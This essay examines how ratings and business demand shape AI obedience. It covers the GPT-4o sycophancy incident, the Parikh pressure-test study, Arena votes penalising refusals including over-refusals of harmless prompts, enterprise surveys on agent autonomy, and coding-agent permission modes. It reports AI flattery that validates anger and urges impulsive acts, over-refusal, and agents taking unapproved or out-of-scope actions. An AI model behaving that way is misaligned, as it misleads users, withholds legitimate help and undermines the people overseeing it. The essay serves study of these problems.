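OpenAI also saw immediately that obedience had a drawback. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The company wrote that the models would have to refuse some instructions, and that getting them to do so reliably was an open research problem.

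### When people approve of what they didn't ask for

Ratings measure approval, so they teach a model to follow instructions as long as raters approve of replies that do, but raters respond to other things too. In one small case, Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain answers, and they suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

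Flattery is a more serious case. Suppose a baker asks for blunt criticism of her plan to open a second shop. She may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises her rare gift for business and omits that the rent would use up her profit. Her rating would then reward the model for ignoring her instruction.

How much this matters depends on what else the developer rewards. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In an invented example, the main signal scores the candid reply 8 and the flattering one 6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 4 and 9.

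| Weight on thumbs | Total for candid reply | Total for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Once the weight on thumbs passes about 29%, training favors flattery, although the baker wants the same thing as before.

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked good separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

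The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. One of them complained in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

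OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users like the model.

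Ryan Lowe, who had led the InstructGPT team with Leike, was surprised that OpenAI hadn't used thumbs data as an additional reward before. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him calling any use of such data risky, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

Short trials may be especially bad at detecting flattery, because compliments that are pleasant at first can become tiresome or worrying with repetition. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It's also possible that some users went on enjoying the flattery while others complained. OpenAI conceded in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each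 week.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests show that some customers care about keeping a model whose behavior they know, which asking users to choose between two replies can't measure. They don't show what the typical user wanted, because people who protest are usually the most attached.

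### Do newer models still give in?

By 2026 models were less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, at least in one large test. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which a user pushes four times for something the model shouldn't give. In one, a user who claims to teach math insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day he didn't take, then says his job depends on it. A third user is about to quit work to trade stocks and wants encouragement.

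Six language models read the transcripts and marked whether the model in each one had held its position or given in. On a sample of 198, their judgments closely matched Parikh's. The tested models gave in about 22% of the time in the three scenes he used to develop the method, and 34% in six harder scenes he wrote afterwards.

More capable models tended to give in less. The rank correlation with a general index of capability was −0.64 in the first set of scenes and −0.69 in the second, where −1 would mean that each model gave in less than every weaker one. The pattern also held within most companies' series of models, whereas earlier research had found that sycophancy grew with model size. Newer models are nearly always more capable, so Parikh can't tell whether capability itself reduces sycophancy or whether developers have trained their recent models differently.

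In the harder scenes, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. Most of that gap comes from one turn in one scene, so it is weak evidence of a general difference between the companies. Parikh also decided what each model ought to do, and some of his choices are debatable. In one scene, a user is leaving nursing school in her last semester to run an Etsy shop and asks the model to just be happy for her. Most current models warn her twice and then apologize for it. Parikh counts this as giving in, though many people would call it tact.

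Newer models give in less, which suggests that something outweighs users' approval in the moment, since training on that approval alone would probably make them give in more. Developers might fear another embarrassment like April 2025, customers might need correct answers, or the newer models might just be better at arithmetic. Parikh tested the models without the extra instructions that companies add to their consumer apps, so the apps may behave differently.

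The test also shows that "does what the user wants" can be ambiguous. A model that keeps answering 45 disobeys the user's latest demand, but a math teacher presumably wants to teach the right answer. The man who asks for the doctor's note does want it, and a model that refuses puts someone else's interests ahead of his.

### Votes against refusals

Users' ratings conflict most openly with limits on what a model will do when the model refuses a request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison had only one prompt and one reply from each model.

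Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest. The model sorted 88% of the replies held back for testing correctly. Pasch called a refusal ethical if the request was declined as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical if the model couldn't do the task, for example because it had no access to current gold prices. He put replies that raise a concern but then try to help in a separate group.

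| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. Refusals could have done badly just because weaker models refuse more or because refusals are short, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one.

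Users were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these were probably over-refusals, where a model declines a harmless request.

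Unsurprisingly, people who ask for something prefer to get it. Anyone can vote in the Arena without registering, and voters aren't paid (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A voter loses nothing by choosing the model that complied, and if the answer helps someone do harm, the harm usually falls on others. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients would have to deal with the consequences of bad answers, so it might want many of the refusals that Arena voters voted against.

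Even so, users who dislike refusals can switch to another model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model market shares. Commercial models gave better replies and held larger shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the commercial ones might take more of the market. A developer that limits its model may therefore lose some customers to a competitor without reducing what those customers can get.

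### A refusal nobody could foresee

Disliking refusals is different from disliking unpredictable refusals. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to handle 1,000 customer questions a day, 100 of them about doses. One product declines every dosage question, so the chain sends those straight to a pharmacist. Another declines only 20, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. The second product answers 80 more questions and would win more votes in the Arena. But with it, the chain must either leave 20 customers a day without an answer or keep a pharmacist ready for all 100 dosage questions.

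We can't tell from Pasch's data which product the chain would buy, because each vote concerns a single reply. A voter can't know whether the model would refuse the same request tomorrow. Predictability also isn't always enough for a buyer. The US Department of Defense, for example, objected to limits that Anthropic had stated openly.

Real models do refuse unpredictably, because they choose their words partly at random. The same model can answer a prompt for one person and refuse it for the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical prompts in the logs of some models where the model answered one and refused the other. In one pair, two people sent Vicuna-13b exactly the same request for a violent speech by a gangster, and the person it refused left while the other carried on.

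Kireyev used these accidents to estimate how many users a refusal itself drives away. He compared people who happened to get a refusal with people who sent similar prompts and happened to get an answer. He counted people as staying if they sent another message in the same conversation.

He could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made people less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, and was 13.4 and 9.8 points for two later versions of GPT-4. He found essentially no drop for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model among the 13. He warns against ranking the models, though, because the drop for the same version of GPT-4o was 7.6 points among ordinary users and 2.9 among a group that sent riskier prompts.

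For the model Koala-13b, people who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, mostly because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. After adjusting for the prompts, Kireyev estimated that a refusal lowered the likelihood of continuing by about 3 points, too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

Users who stay aren't necessarily satisfied, either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed, if anything, to make people stay, but 78% of the messages they sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Some sent empty messages to make the model try again. If a buyer's employees learn that the model may comply on the second attempt, the limit does little for the buyer.

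Kireyev's method works only where refusals are partly random. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and it refused the same ones so consistently that he had too few comparable answers to measure the penalty for refusing. His results therefore omit the refusals a business could most easily plan around.

The same model may also refuse differently depending on how people access it. *Dual Standards* (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found stricter moderation on their websites than through their developer interfaces. Moderation affected 18% of website replies for both chatbots. A firm that tries a chatbot on the website and then builds a product through the developer interface can't assume that the refusals will match.

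### Softening the refusal

Developers can make users less dissatisfied with refusals by changing how a model declines. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals did better, and so did those that engaged with what the user had asked. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an explanation raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But people were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Training a model only on satisfaction would therefore push it to make up an answer rather than say that it couldn't give one.

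People's views of what a model ought to do also seem to depend on how it behaves. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether people thought its response was ethically appropriate, while whether the user meant harm explained almost none. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to where a model's limits should be, since people may judge a refusal mostly by its manner.

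In 2025 OpenAI adopted an approach it calls safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. OpenAI now trains a model to be as helpful as it can while keeping the reply itself safe, instead of training it to decide whether to answer or refuse a request. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may want to avoid an accident or cause one. The model can name the products to keep apart without explaining how to produce the most gas.

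Pasch's votes suggest that users would prefer this to a refusal. A reply that raised an ethical concern and then tried to help beat an ordinary answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for an ethical refusal. The benefit to a business is less clear, because software can easily detect a flat refusal and pass the customer to a person, but it may miss an omission in a polite, helpful reply.

### One reply at a time

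Ratings thus reward a model for complying in the current conversation, and sometimes for pleasing the user when complying would have pleased them less. They are much weaker evidence of whether people want a system with goals that last from one conversation to the next. InstructGPT's training treated each reply as a complete episode, so the model received no reward for what happened afterwards. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one exchange, and Kireyev looked only as far as the user's next message.

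A shopping assistant could have a lasting aim of its own, such as increasing one shoe company's sales, and still recommend that company only when its shoes were a reasonable choice. Each customer would see only that the shoes were decent, and might well give a thumbs-up. An assistant with no such aim would earn the same ratings, so training on them wouldn't favor either one. GPT-4o's flattery didn't require a lasting aim either, since a habit of praising whoever was typing would have been enough to earn the thumbs-up.

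## What large companies ask of AI agents, and what they deploy

Unlike most people who rate chatbot replies, a company that lets an agent pay suppliers or answer customers has to live with the consequences, and it sees how the agent behaves over months. In 2026 several consulting and software firms asked executives at large companies how much freedom they give AI. The share who said their AI acts without human approval ranged from 10% to more than half, depending on the survey.

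### What executives say

*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at large companies or government bodies that already used agents. EY conducted the survey with the research company Oxford Economics in July and August 2026. Agents could make or approve material business decisions in 41% of these organizations, start financial transactions in 21%, and sign contracts in 19%. But 55% of the leaders named the agents' reliability or judgment as one of the top three barriers to using them.

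Avanade, a technology consultancy, hired the polling firm Vanson Bourne to survey 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 45% put governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% put deploying AI as fast as possible among theirs. Most also wanted AI projects approved faster, and 91% of that group wanted approval and monitoring to work better too. These wishes are compatible because an approval process can be both slow and bad at catching problems.

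Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries. TCS (2026) reports that only 10% of companies let agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions or business areas. The leaders ranked security, risk and governance as the biggest influence on how they deploy AI, ahead of cost and speed.

The most restrictive answers come from large US companies. *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* summarizes a November study by PYMNTS, a publisher that covers payments. In the study, 89% of companies used agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The summary doesn't say how many people answered, but PYMNTS questioned 60 executives for *AI at Work*, a related survey in July. In a sample of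 that size, 20% would be 12 people, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Adoption had been much lower a year earlier. According to PYMNTS's *2025* (2025), 85% of the chief financial officers it surveyed in May 2025 had no plans to use agents, and in July only 11% were testing them. The surveys questioned different people, so comparing them doesn't give a precise growth rate, but companies clearly took up agents quickly.

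Most of the survey sponsors sell something that the results make look necessary. EY, Avanade and TCS advise companies on deploying AI, and it helps them if executives believe that agents are valuable but hard to control. Firms that sell automation tend to publish more enthusiastic findings. For example, The New Indian Express' *AI is quietly replacing decision-makers, not just jobs* reports that 76% of the 173 leaders HCLSoftware surveyed put agents and autonomous systems at the top of their agendas. Sponsors can get the results they want without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline.

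### Why the figures differ so much

The surveys asked about different things.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avanade | AI that can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| EY | Organizations where agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| PYMNTS | Companies that would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently | 20% |
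| TCS | Companies where agents carry out decisions without approval across several functions | 10% |

A furniture retailer might have three AI systems: a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, an agent that issues refunds of up to $50, and another agent that drafts supplier contracts for a manager to sign. Nobody routinely reviews the chatbot's answers or the refunds. The retailer would count toward Avanade's figure, which covers chatbots and process automation as well as agents. It wouldn't count toward TCS's, because both of its unsupervised systems work in customer service. It might count toward EY's, depending on whether the executive considered refunds material.

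The organizations in EY's figure may also still have people check the decisions. EY surveyed only organizations that use agents, so its percentages will be higher than those from a survey of companies in general. For example, if 80% of companies used agents and 41% of those delegated material decisions, 33% of all companies would be delegating them.

Two surveys from the same sponsor can produce quite different numbers. TCS also surveyed more than 800 retail executives, and Apparel Resources reports that 24% of retailers used AI for autonomous decision-making. That is more than twice the 10% in TCS's general study, although most of the retailers were at an early stage with AI. The retail question covered AI in general and didn't require the decisions to span several functions.

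Surveys also use the word "supervised" in more than one way. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* covers a survey of 545 executives by Genpact, a business services company, and HFS Research. Nearly 80% of their organizations ran agents in supervised modes, meaning that people kept the final say over most actions. But in Genpact's *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, "supervised autonomy" means that an agent acts alone within set limits and refers only exceptions to a person. A manager who approves every payment and one who sees one in a hundred could therefore both call their agents supervised.

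StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă* describes a later Genpact survey of more than 2,000 executives, in which AI led or fully managed 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share a year before. People still made or checked the decision in at least 87% of cases. Both figures can be true because an agent can do most of the work in a process while having little autonomy. For example, it might collect a loan applicant's documents, score the application and recommend a decision, which a clerk then approves.

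The surveys suggest that many companies let AI handle routine matters according to set rules, a sizeable minority give agents some authority over important decisions, and few let agents make decisions on their own across the whole business.

### Approval that may not mean much

Executives sound less cautious when asked to weigh control against speed. *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 500 technology industry leaders by EY's US firm. In it, 85% said their organizations put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustive vetting and dealt with risks as they arose. The word "exhaustive" makes the careful option sound unattractive, and technology companies often sell AI as well as buy it. Still, the leaders said that 52% of their departments' AI projects had no formal approval or oversight, and the question's wording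 is less likely to explain that figure.

Human approval can also be a formality. The polling company Harris surveyed 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Dayanand reports in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that 72% would approve an agent's critical decisions even if they couldn't review the reasons for them. Only 19% always required the agent to show its work. A clerk who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so requiring her approval may barely limit what the agent does.

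EY similarly found that 62% of organizations had capable human judgment covering most or all agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent.

Companies also keep using agents that misbehave. In a survey for OneTrust, which sells governance software, nearly half of respondents said AI had taken an unapproved action at least once in the past year. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 87% of the organizations encouraged the use of agents, including 40% that were still developing their controls. In EY's survey, 99% had experienced a problem or near miss that required someone to step in. EY included harmless actions that somebody blocked and didn't measure severity, so most of these incidents could have been trivial. As in the earlier invoice example, a company may tolerate mistakes that cost less than the labor the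 agent saves.

Better control may lead companies to grant agents more autonomy. Only 6% of the organizations in EY's survey, or about 105, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. EY warns that this is only a correlation. Companies enthusiastic about agents might both buy more monitoring software and trust agents more.

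### What working agents are allowed to do

The engineers who build a company's agents usually know the limits on them better than its executives do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from 86 people whose agents were already in production or in pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some figures are based on far fewer answers.

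Of the 60 respondents who said how long their agents ran, 68% had agents that took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% had agents that took fewer than five. Agents in research prototypes took many more steps.

Most of the agents also had little choice about what to do next. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, engineers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps medical staff get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It carries out each task by itself, but it can't decide that the patient would be better served by a different insurer. People have supplied most of the strategy here, whereas Grace expected buyers to pay for agents because they automate strategy. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with automatic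 checks on the results.

Other teams limited what the agent could access or change. One agent investigates software failures and writes bug reports but can't change the running system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it, so it can't open files that the employee can't. About half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own staff. Several interviewed teams chose to start with staff because mistakes matter less there and someone is nearby to correct them.

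The teams mostly controlled their agents with written instructions. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training. They found retraining laborious, and they would have had to repeat it whenever the developer released a new model. Agents that dealt with outside clients sometimes had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), because teams kept adding rules and exceptions. This method works only if the model follows the prompt, so the teams depended heavily on steerability.

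Most survey respondents (74%) relied on people to check the results, such as nurses or engineers who could tell whether an answer was right. About half (52%) had a language model judge the output, usually alongside human review. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They compared versions on live users or asked experts instead.

Pan and colleagues also asked practitioners to rank their difficulties. Only 29 people answered. Eleven (38%) put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while five (17%) chose compliance and one (3%) chose governance. They were ranking what was hard, which can differ from what is important, so their answers don't necessarily contradict the surveys in which executives put governance at the top. For example, a company that allows its agent only to read files has solved much of its governance problem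 before the engineers start work.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately trade capability for control, and they think human oversight may last as a design principle. But the teams they interviewed said they limited steps partly because the models planned unpredictably and the problems were complex, so the limits may instead reflect what current models can do reliably. A team that stops its agent after ten steps because the eleventh is often wrong will raise the limit when the models improve, while a team that wants a person to make the decision will keep it.

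The study can't show which kind of team is more common. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own networks and through events at Berkeley, and they excluded agents that never reached a pilot. If companies were stopping agents early mainly because of errors, later surveys should find much longer runs. EY found that 41% of organizations delegated material decisions by mid-2026, which is consistent with companies loosening control somewhat, though EY asked different people a different question.

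### Three ways to let an agent buy things

In 2026, the consulting firm BCG surveyed more than 200 chief information officers and procurement staff about agents that find vendors, analyze contracts and monitor suppliers in technology procurement. BCG distinguishes three modes of deployment, illustrated here with an order for laptops.

| Mode | What the agent does | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Recommends, while people make every decision and take every action | Compares three suppliers and suggests one |
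| Low-level autonomy | Does the work, but people approve significant decisions | Prepares the order for a manager to approve |
| High-level autonomy | Decides and acts within boundaries the organization sets | Places the order if it is within budget |

A clear majority of companies kept a person in control. The most common organizational barrier was trust in autonomous decisions, which 71% of respondents named. Security and intellectual property risks came next at 66%, and 53% were concerned about who would be accountable for an agent's actions.

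Most organizations with less than three years of AI experience still relied on human oversight, and those with more advanced deployments tended to have invested more in AI. Companies may therefore give agents more autonomy as they learn to trust them, although early adopters may simply be bolder.

Even in BCG's most autonomous mode, the agent works within limits chosen by the company using it. A procurement manager who moves from the first mode to the third gives up many small decisions, but she still decides what to buy and how much to spend. BCG has no mode in which the agent picks its own objectives, presumably because procurement departments haven't asked for one.

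### Terms that would give a buyer control

A company that cares about control can require it in the contract. In the table's invented example, a retailer pays a software supplier for an agent that orders stock. The right-hand column shows what companies report about the same kind of control in practice.

| Subject | Term in the invented contract | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may order only from approved suppliers and can't open payroll files | Some teams give agents read-only access or the user's own permissions (Pan and colleagues) |
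| Logging | The supplier records every action and the data behind it | About 5% of chief data officers can fully trace agents' decisions (Dayanand) |
| Approval | A manager approves any order above $5,000 | 23% apply human judgment consistently to every agent (EY) |
| Model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old model available meanwhile | Some teams run old models alongside new ones because upgrades break their agents (Pan and colleagues) |
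| Shutdown | The retailer can stop the agent at any time, and the supplier then cancels pending orders | 65% can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately (EY) |

The retailer could enforce some of these terms without the supplier's help. Its own ordering software can reject an unapproved vendor or hold an order over $5,000 until a manager has seen it. A contract matters more for model changes, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, the retailer can't keep using an old version once the developer withdraws it.

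Such changes caused trouble for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. The teams had fitted their prompts and tests to a particular model's behavior, and a newer model could break those prompts and tests even if it was more capable. They wanted their agents to behave consistently over time, and some paid to run two models to achieve this. Consistency is not quite the same as steerability. A model could follow instructions well but interpret them slightly differently from its predecessor, and a company with hundreds of carefully worded rules would still have to test them all again.

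Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done, so the retailer's shutdown term includes canceling pending orders. Otherwise, the retailer could switch the agent off within a second and still receive 3,000 garden chairs that the agent had already ordered.

Some of the interviewed teams had contracts that barred model providers from training on the teams' user data, which in one case included medical records. Confidentiality matters to many buyers, since 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. Providers will accept such limits on their own conduct to win a sale, but these contracts don't govern how the agent behaves.

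### Paying and switching

Executives most often say that control comes first when they choose a supplier. CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents, surveyed 500 senior leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees. According to Digital Commerce 360, 34% named security and governance as the top factor in judging an agent platform, followed by integration with existing systems at 30% and reliability and performance at 24%. Only 2% put the time to see benefits and the return on investment first.

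Large companies do care about returns. TCS found that 39% of companies were still assessing whether their AI projects were worth the computing costs. Digital Commerce 360 suggests that the executives assume agents are worthwhile and worry about whether they can deploy them safely. People often name the factor that separates their options, even when other factors also matter to them. A traveler choosing among three flights at the same price might say she chose by departure time, but she would have cared about the price if one had cost twice as much.

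When choosing models, however, most teams put capability first. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used proprietary models. Engineers typically tried the most powerful ones they could get and kept whichever did best on their own tasks. Price had little influence, because running even an expensive model cost far less than the nurses or senior engineers whose time it saved. The other three teams chose open-source models because they had huge volumes of work or because regulations stopped them from sharing data.

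These teams chose models for their capability, but their tests may also have rewarded obedience. Even a capable model will do badly on the insurance task if it skips the medical review and goes straight to identifying risks. The teams' choices therefore don't show how much they would have paid for steerability alone.

The clearest case of switching to gain control involves the software around the model, which 17 of the 20 teams had built themselves. Two others started with ready-made frameworks such as CrewAI's and replaced them with their own software before going into production. Teams that built their own wanted more flexibility and control and fewer dependencies on outside code, and some had security policies that ruled out certain outside software. Building their own software takes engineers' time, so these companies paid their own staff for this control, rather than a model developer.

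Companies that require human approval are also paying for control. Suppose a firm's employees handle 200 approvals a day, each taking three minutes, and their time costs $50 an hour. The approvals take 10 hours and cost $500 a day. If the firm keeps approvals it could drop, it must think they are worth at least that much. It should be willing to pay up to $500 a day more for an agent that was just as safe without them. Developers could therefore earn a lot from more dependable agents.

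Buyers put less pressure on developers if they can't easily leave. In TCS's study, 90% of leaders said that independence from any one model was important to their investment decisions, but only 7% had a company-wide plan for switching providers. Independence also helps companies bargain over price and comply with rules on where data is stored, so the 90% doesn't measure demand for better-behaved models. A company that has spent months fitting its prompts to one model may tolerate a fair amount of bad behavior before switching to another.

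The controls that companies build can also hide a model's faults. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, even if it would do so with wider access, so its owner has no deletion to report to the developer. If a thousand companies restrict their agents this way, the developer hears mostly about wrong answers and slow replies. It will hear about deletions only when companies begin to grant wider access, and by then they will depend much more on how the model behaves.

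## How much freedom programmers give coding agents

Programmers' use of coding agents gives more direct evidence of how much freedom people allow agents than executives' survey estimates do, because the software can log every action a programmer approves, refuses or interrupts. Programmers also adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's developer interface, and that no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

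### The loop and the permission prompt

A coding agent is a language model that can read and change a programmer's files and run commands on her computer. Suppose she asks one to fix a booking website that shows the wrong date to customers in Australia. The agent finds the code that handles dates, reads it and changes a line. It then runs the site's tests. If any fail, it reads the error messages, makes another change and runs the tests again. It continues until the tests pass or it gets stuck, and then reports back. Everything from her request to its report is one turn.

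*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 real sessions with coding agents and found that more than 45% of the agents' actions were commands. Commands need more care than edits because a programmer can read and undo an edit, while a command might delete a database and leave no trace in the code.

The agent's settings determine which actions wait for her approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five main modes.

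| Mode | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The programmer approves each action |
| Accept edits | Edits go ahead, but most commands wait for approval |
| Plan | The agent reads the code and proposes a plan without changing anything |
| Auto | A classifier checks each action and holds back those that look destructive or irreversible |
| Bypass permissions | Nothing |

According to Anthropic's documentation, she can switch modes mid-session by pressing two keys. She might plan the date fix in one mode and let the agent carry it out in another. Anthropic also protects certain files. The agent can almost never change them without asking, unless she has chosen the last mode.

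### Anthropic's study of its users

Anthropic's study covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, the company measured autonomy mainly by how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. This is a rough measure, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because a fast-growing group of new users gave the agent less freedom, and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

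The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that this growth came not only from better models but also from people learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger tasks. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. For comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. At that rate, a programmer who needs her booking site to work has a good reason to give the agent less freedom.

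More experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

These figures may reflect differences between users rather than changes in each person's behavior. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the start.

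### Watching instead of approving

Programmers who approve everything in advance also interrupt more often, because that is how they stop a step they would otherwise have refused. Suppose the agent fixing the booking site needs 20 steps, and at the twelfth it starts rewriting the payment page, which nobody asked for. A beginner in manual mode approves 11 steps and refuses the twelfth, making 12 decisions without interrupting. An experienced programmer lets the agent run, sees the payment page changing and stops it at step 13. He has made only one decision, but because it was an interruption, in Anthropic's data he looks both more trusting and more inclined to interfere.

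Both programmers kept the agent on task, but the one who watched it work noticed its mistake only afterwards. That does little harm if he can restore the old page. If the twelfth step had deleted the customers' bookings, only manual approval, of the two methods, would have saved them.

People's reasons for interrupting fit this explanation. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks and so have more to correct.

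Anthropic's own staff stepped in less often between August and December 2025, going from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while the coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less simply because the agent made fewer mistakes.

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A buyer who wants control would value this if the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some may be unnecessary and others may come too late.

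### Checking the seller's figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from a finding that customers grant more freedom while staying in charge. It also used its own model to classify the sessions, and its researchers could not read most of them because of privacy rules. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University offer an independent check, using sessions from open-source programmers who chose to publish their logs. About 69% of that data involves Claude Code.

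| Claude Code turns | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) length | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | About 42 to 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent writes |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% |

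The lengths are broadly similar, but the last row contradicts Anthropic's results, because users in the Stanford data stopped the agent more often than it stopped to consult them. The two teams studied different people and may have counted different things as a question. Only 13% of the stops that Anthropic classified were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. More often, the agent was offering a choice between approaches or waiting for test results. Buyers therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice when it needs guidance.

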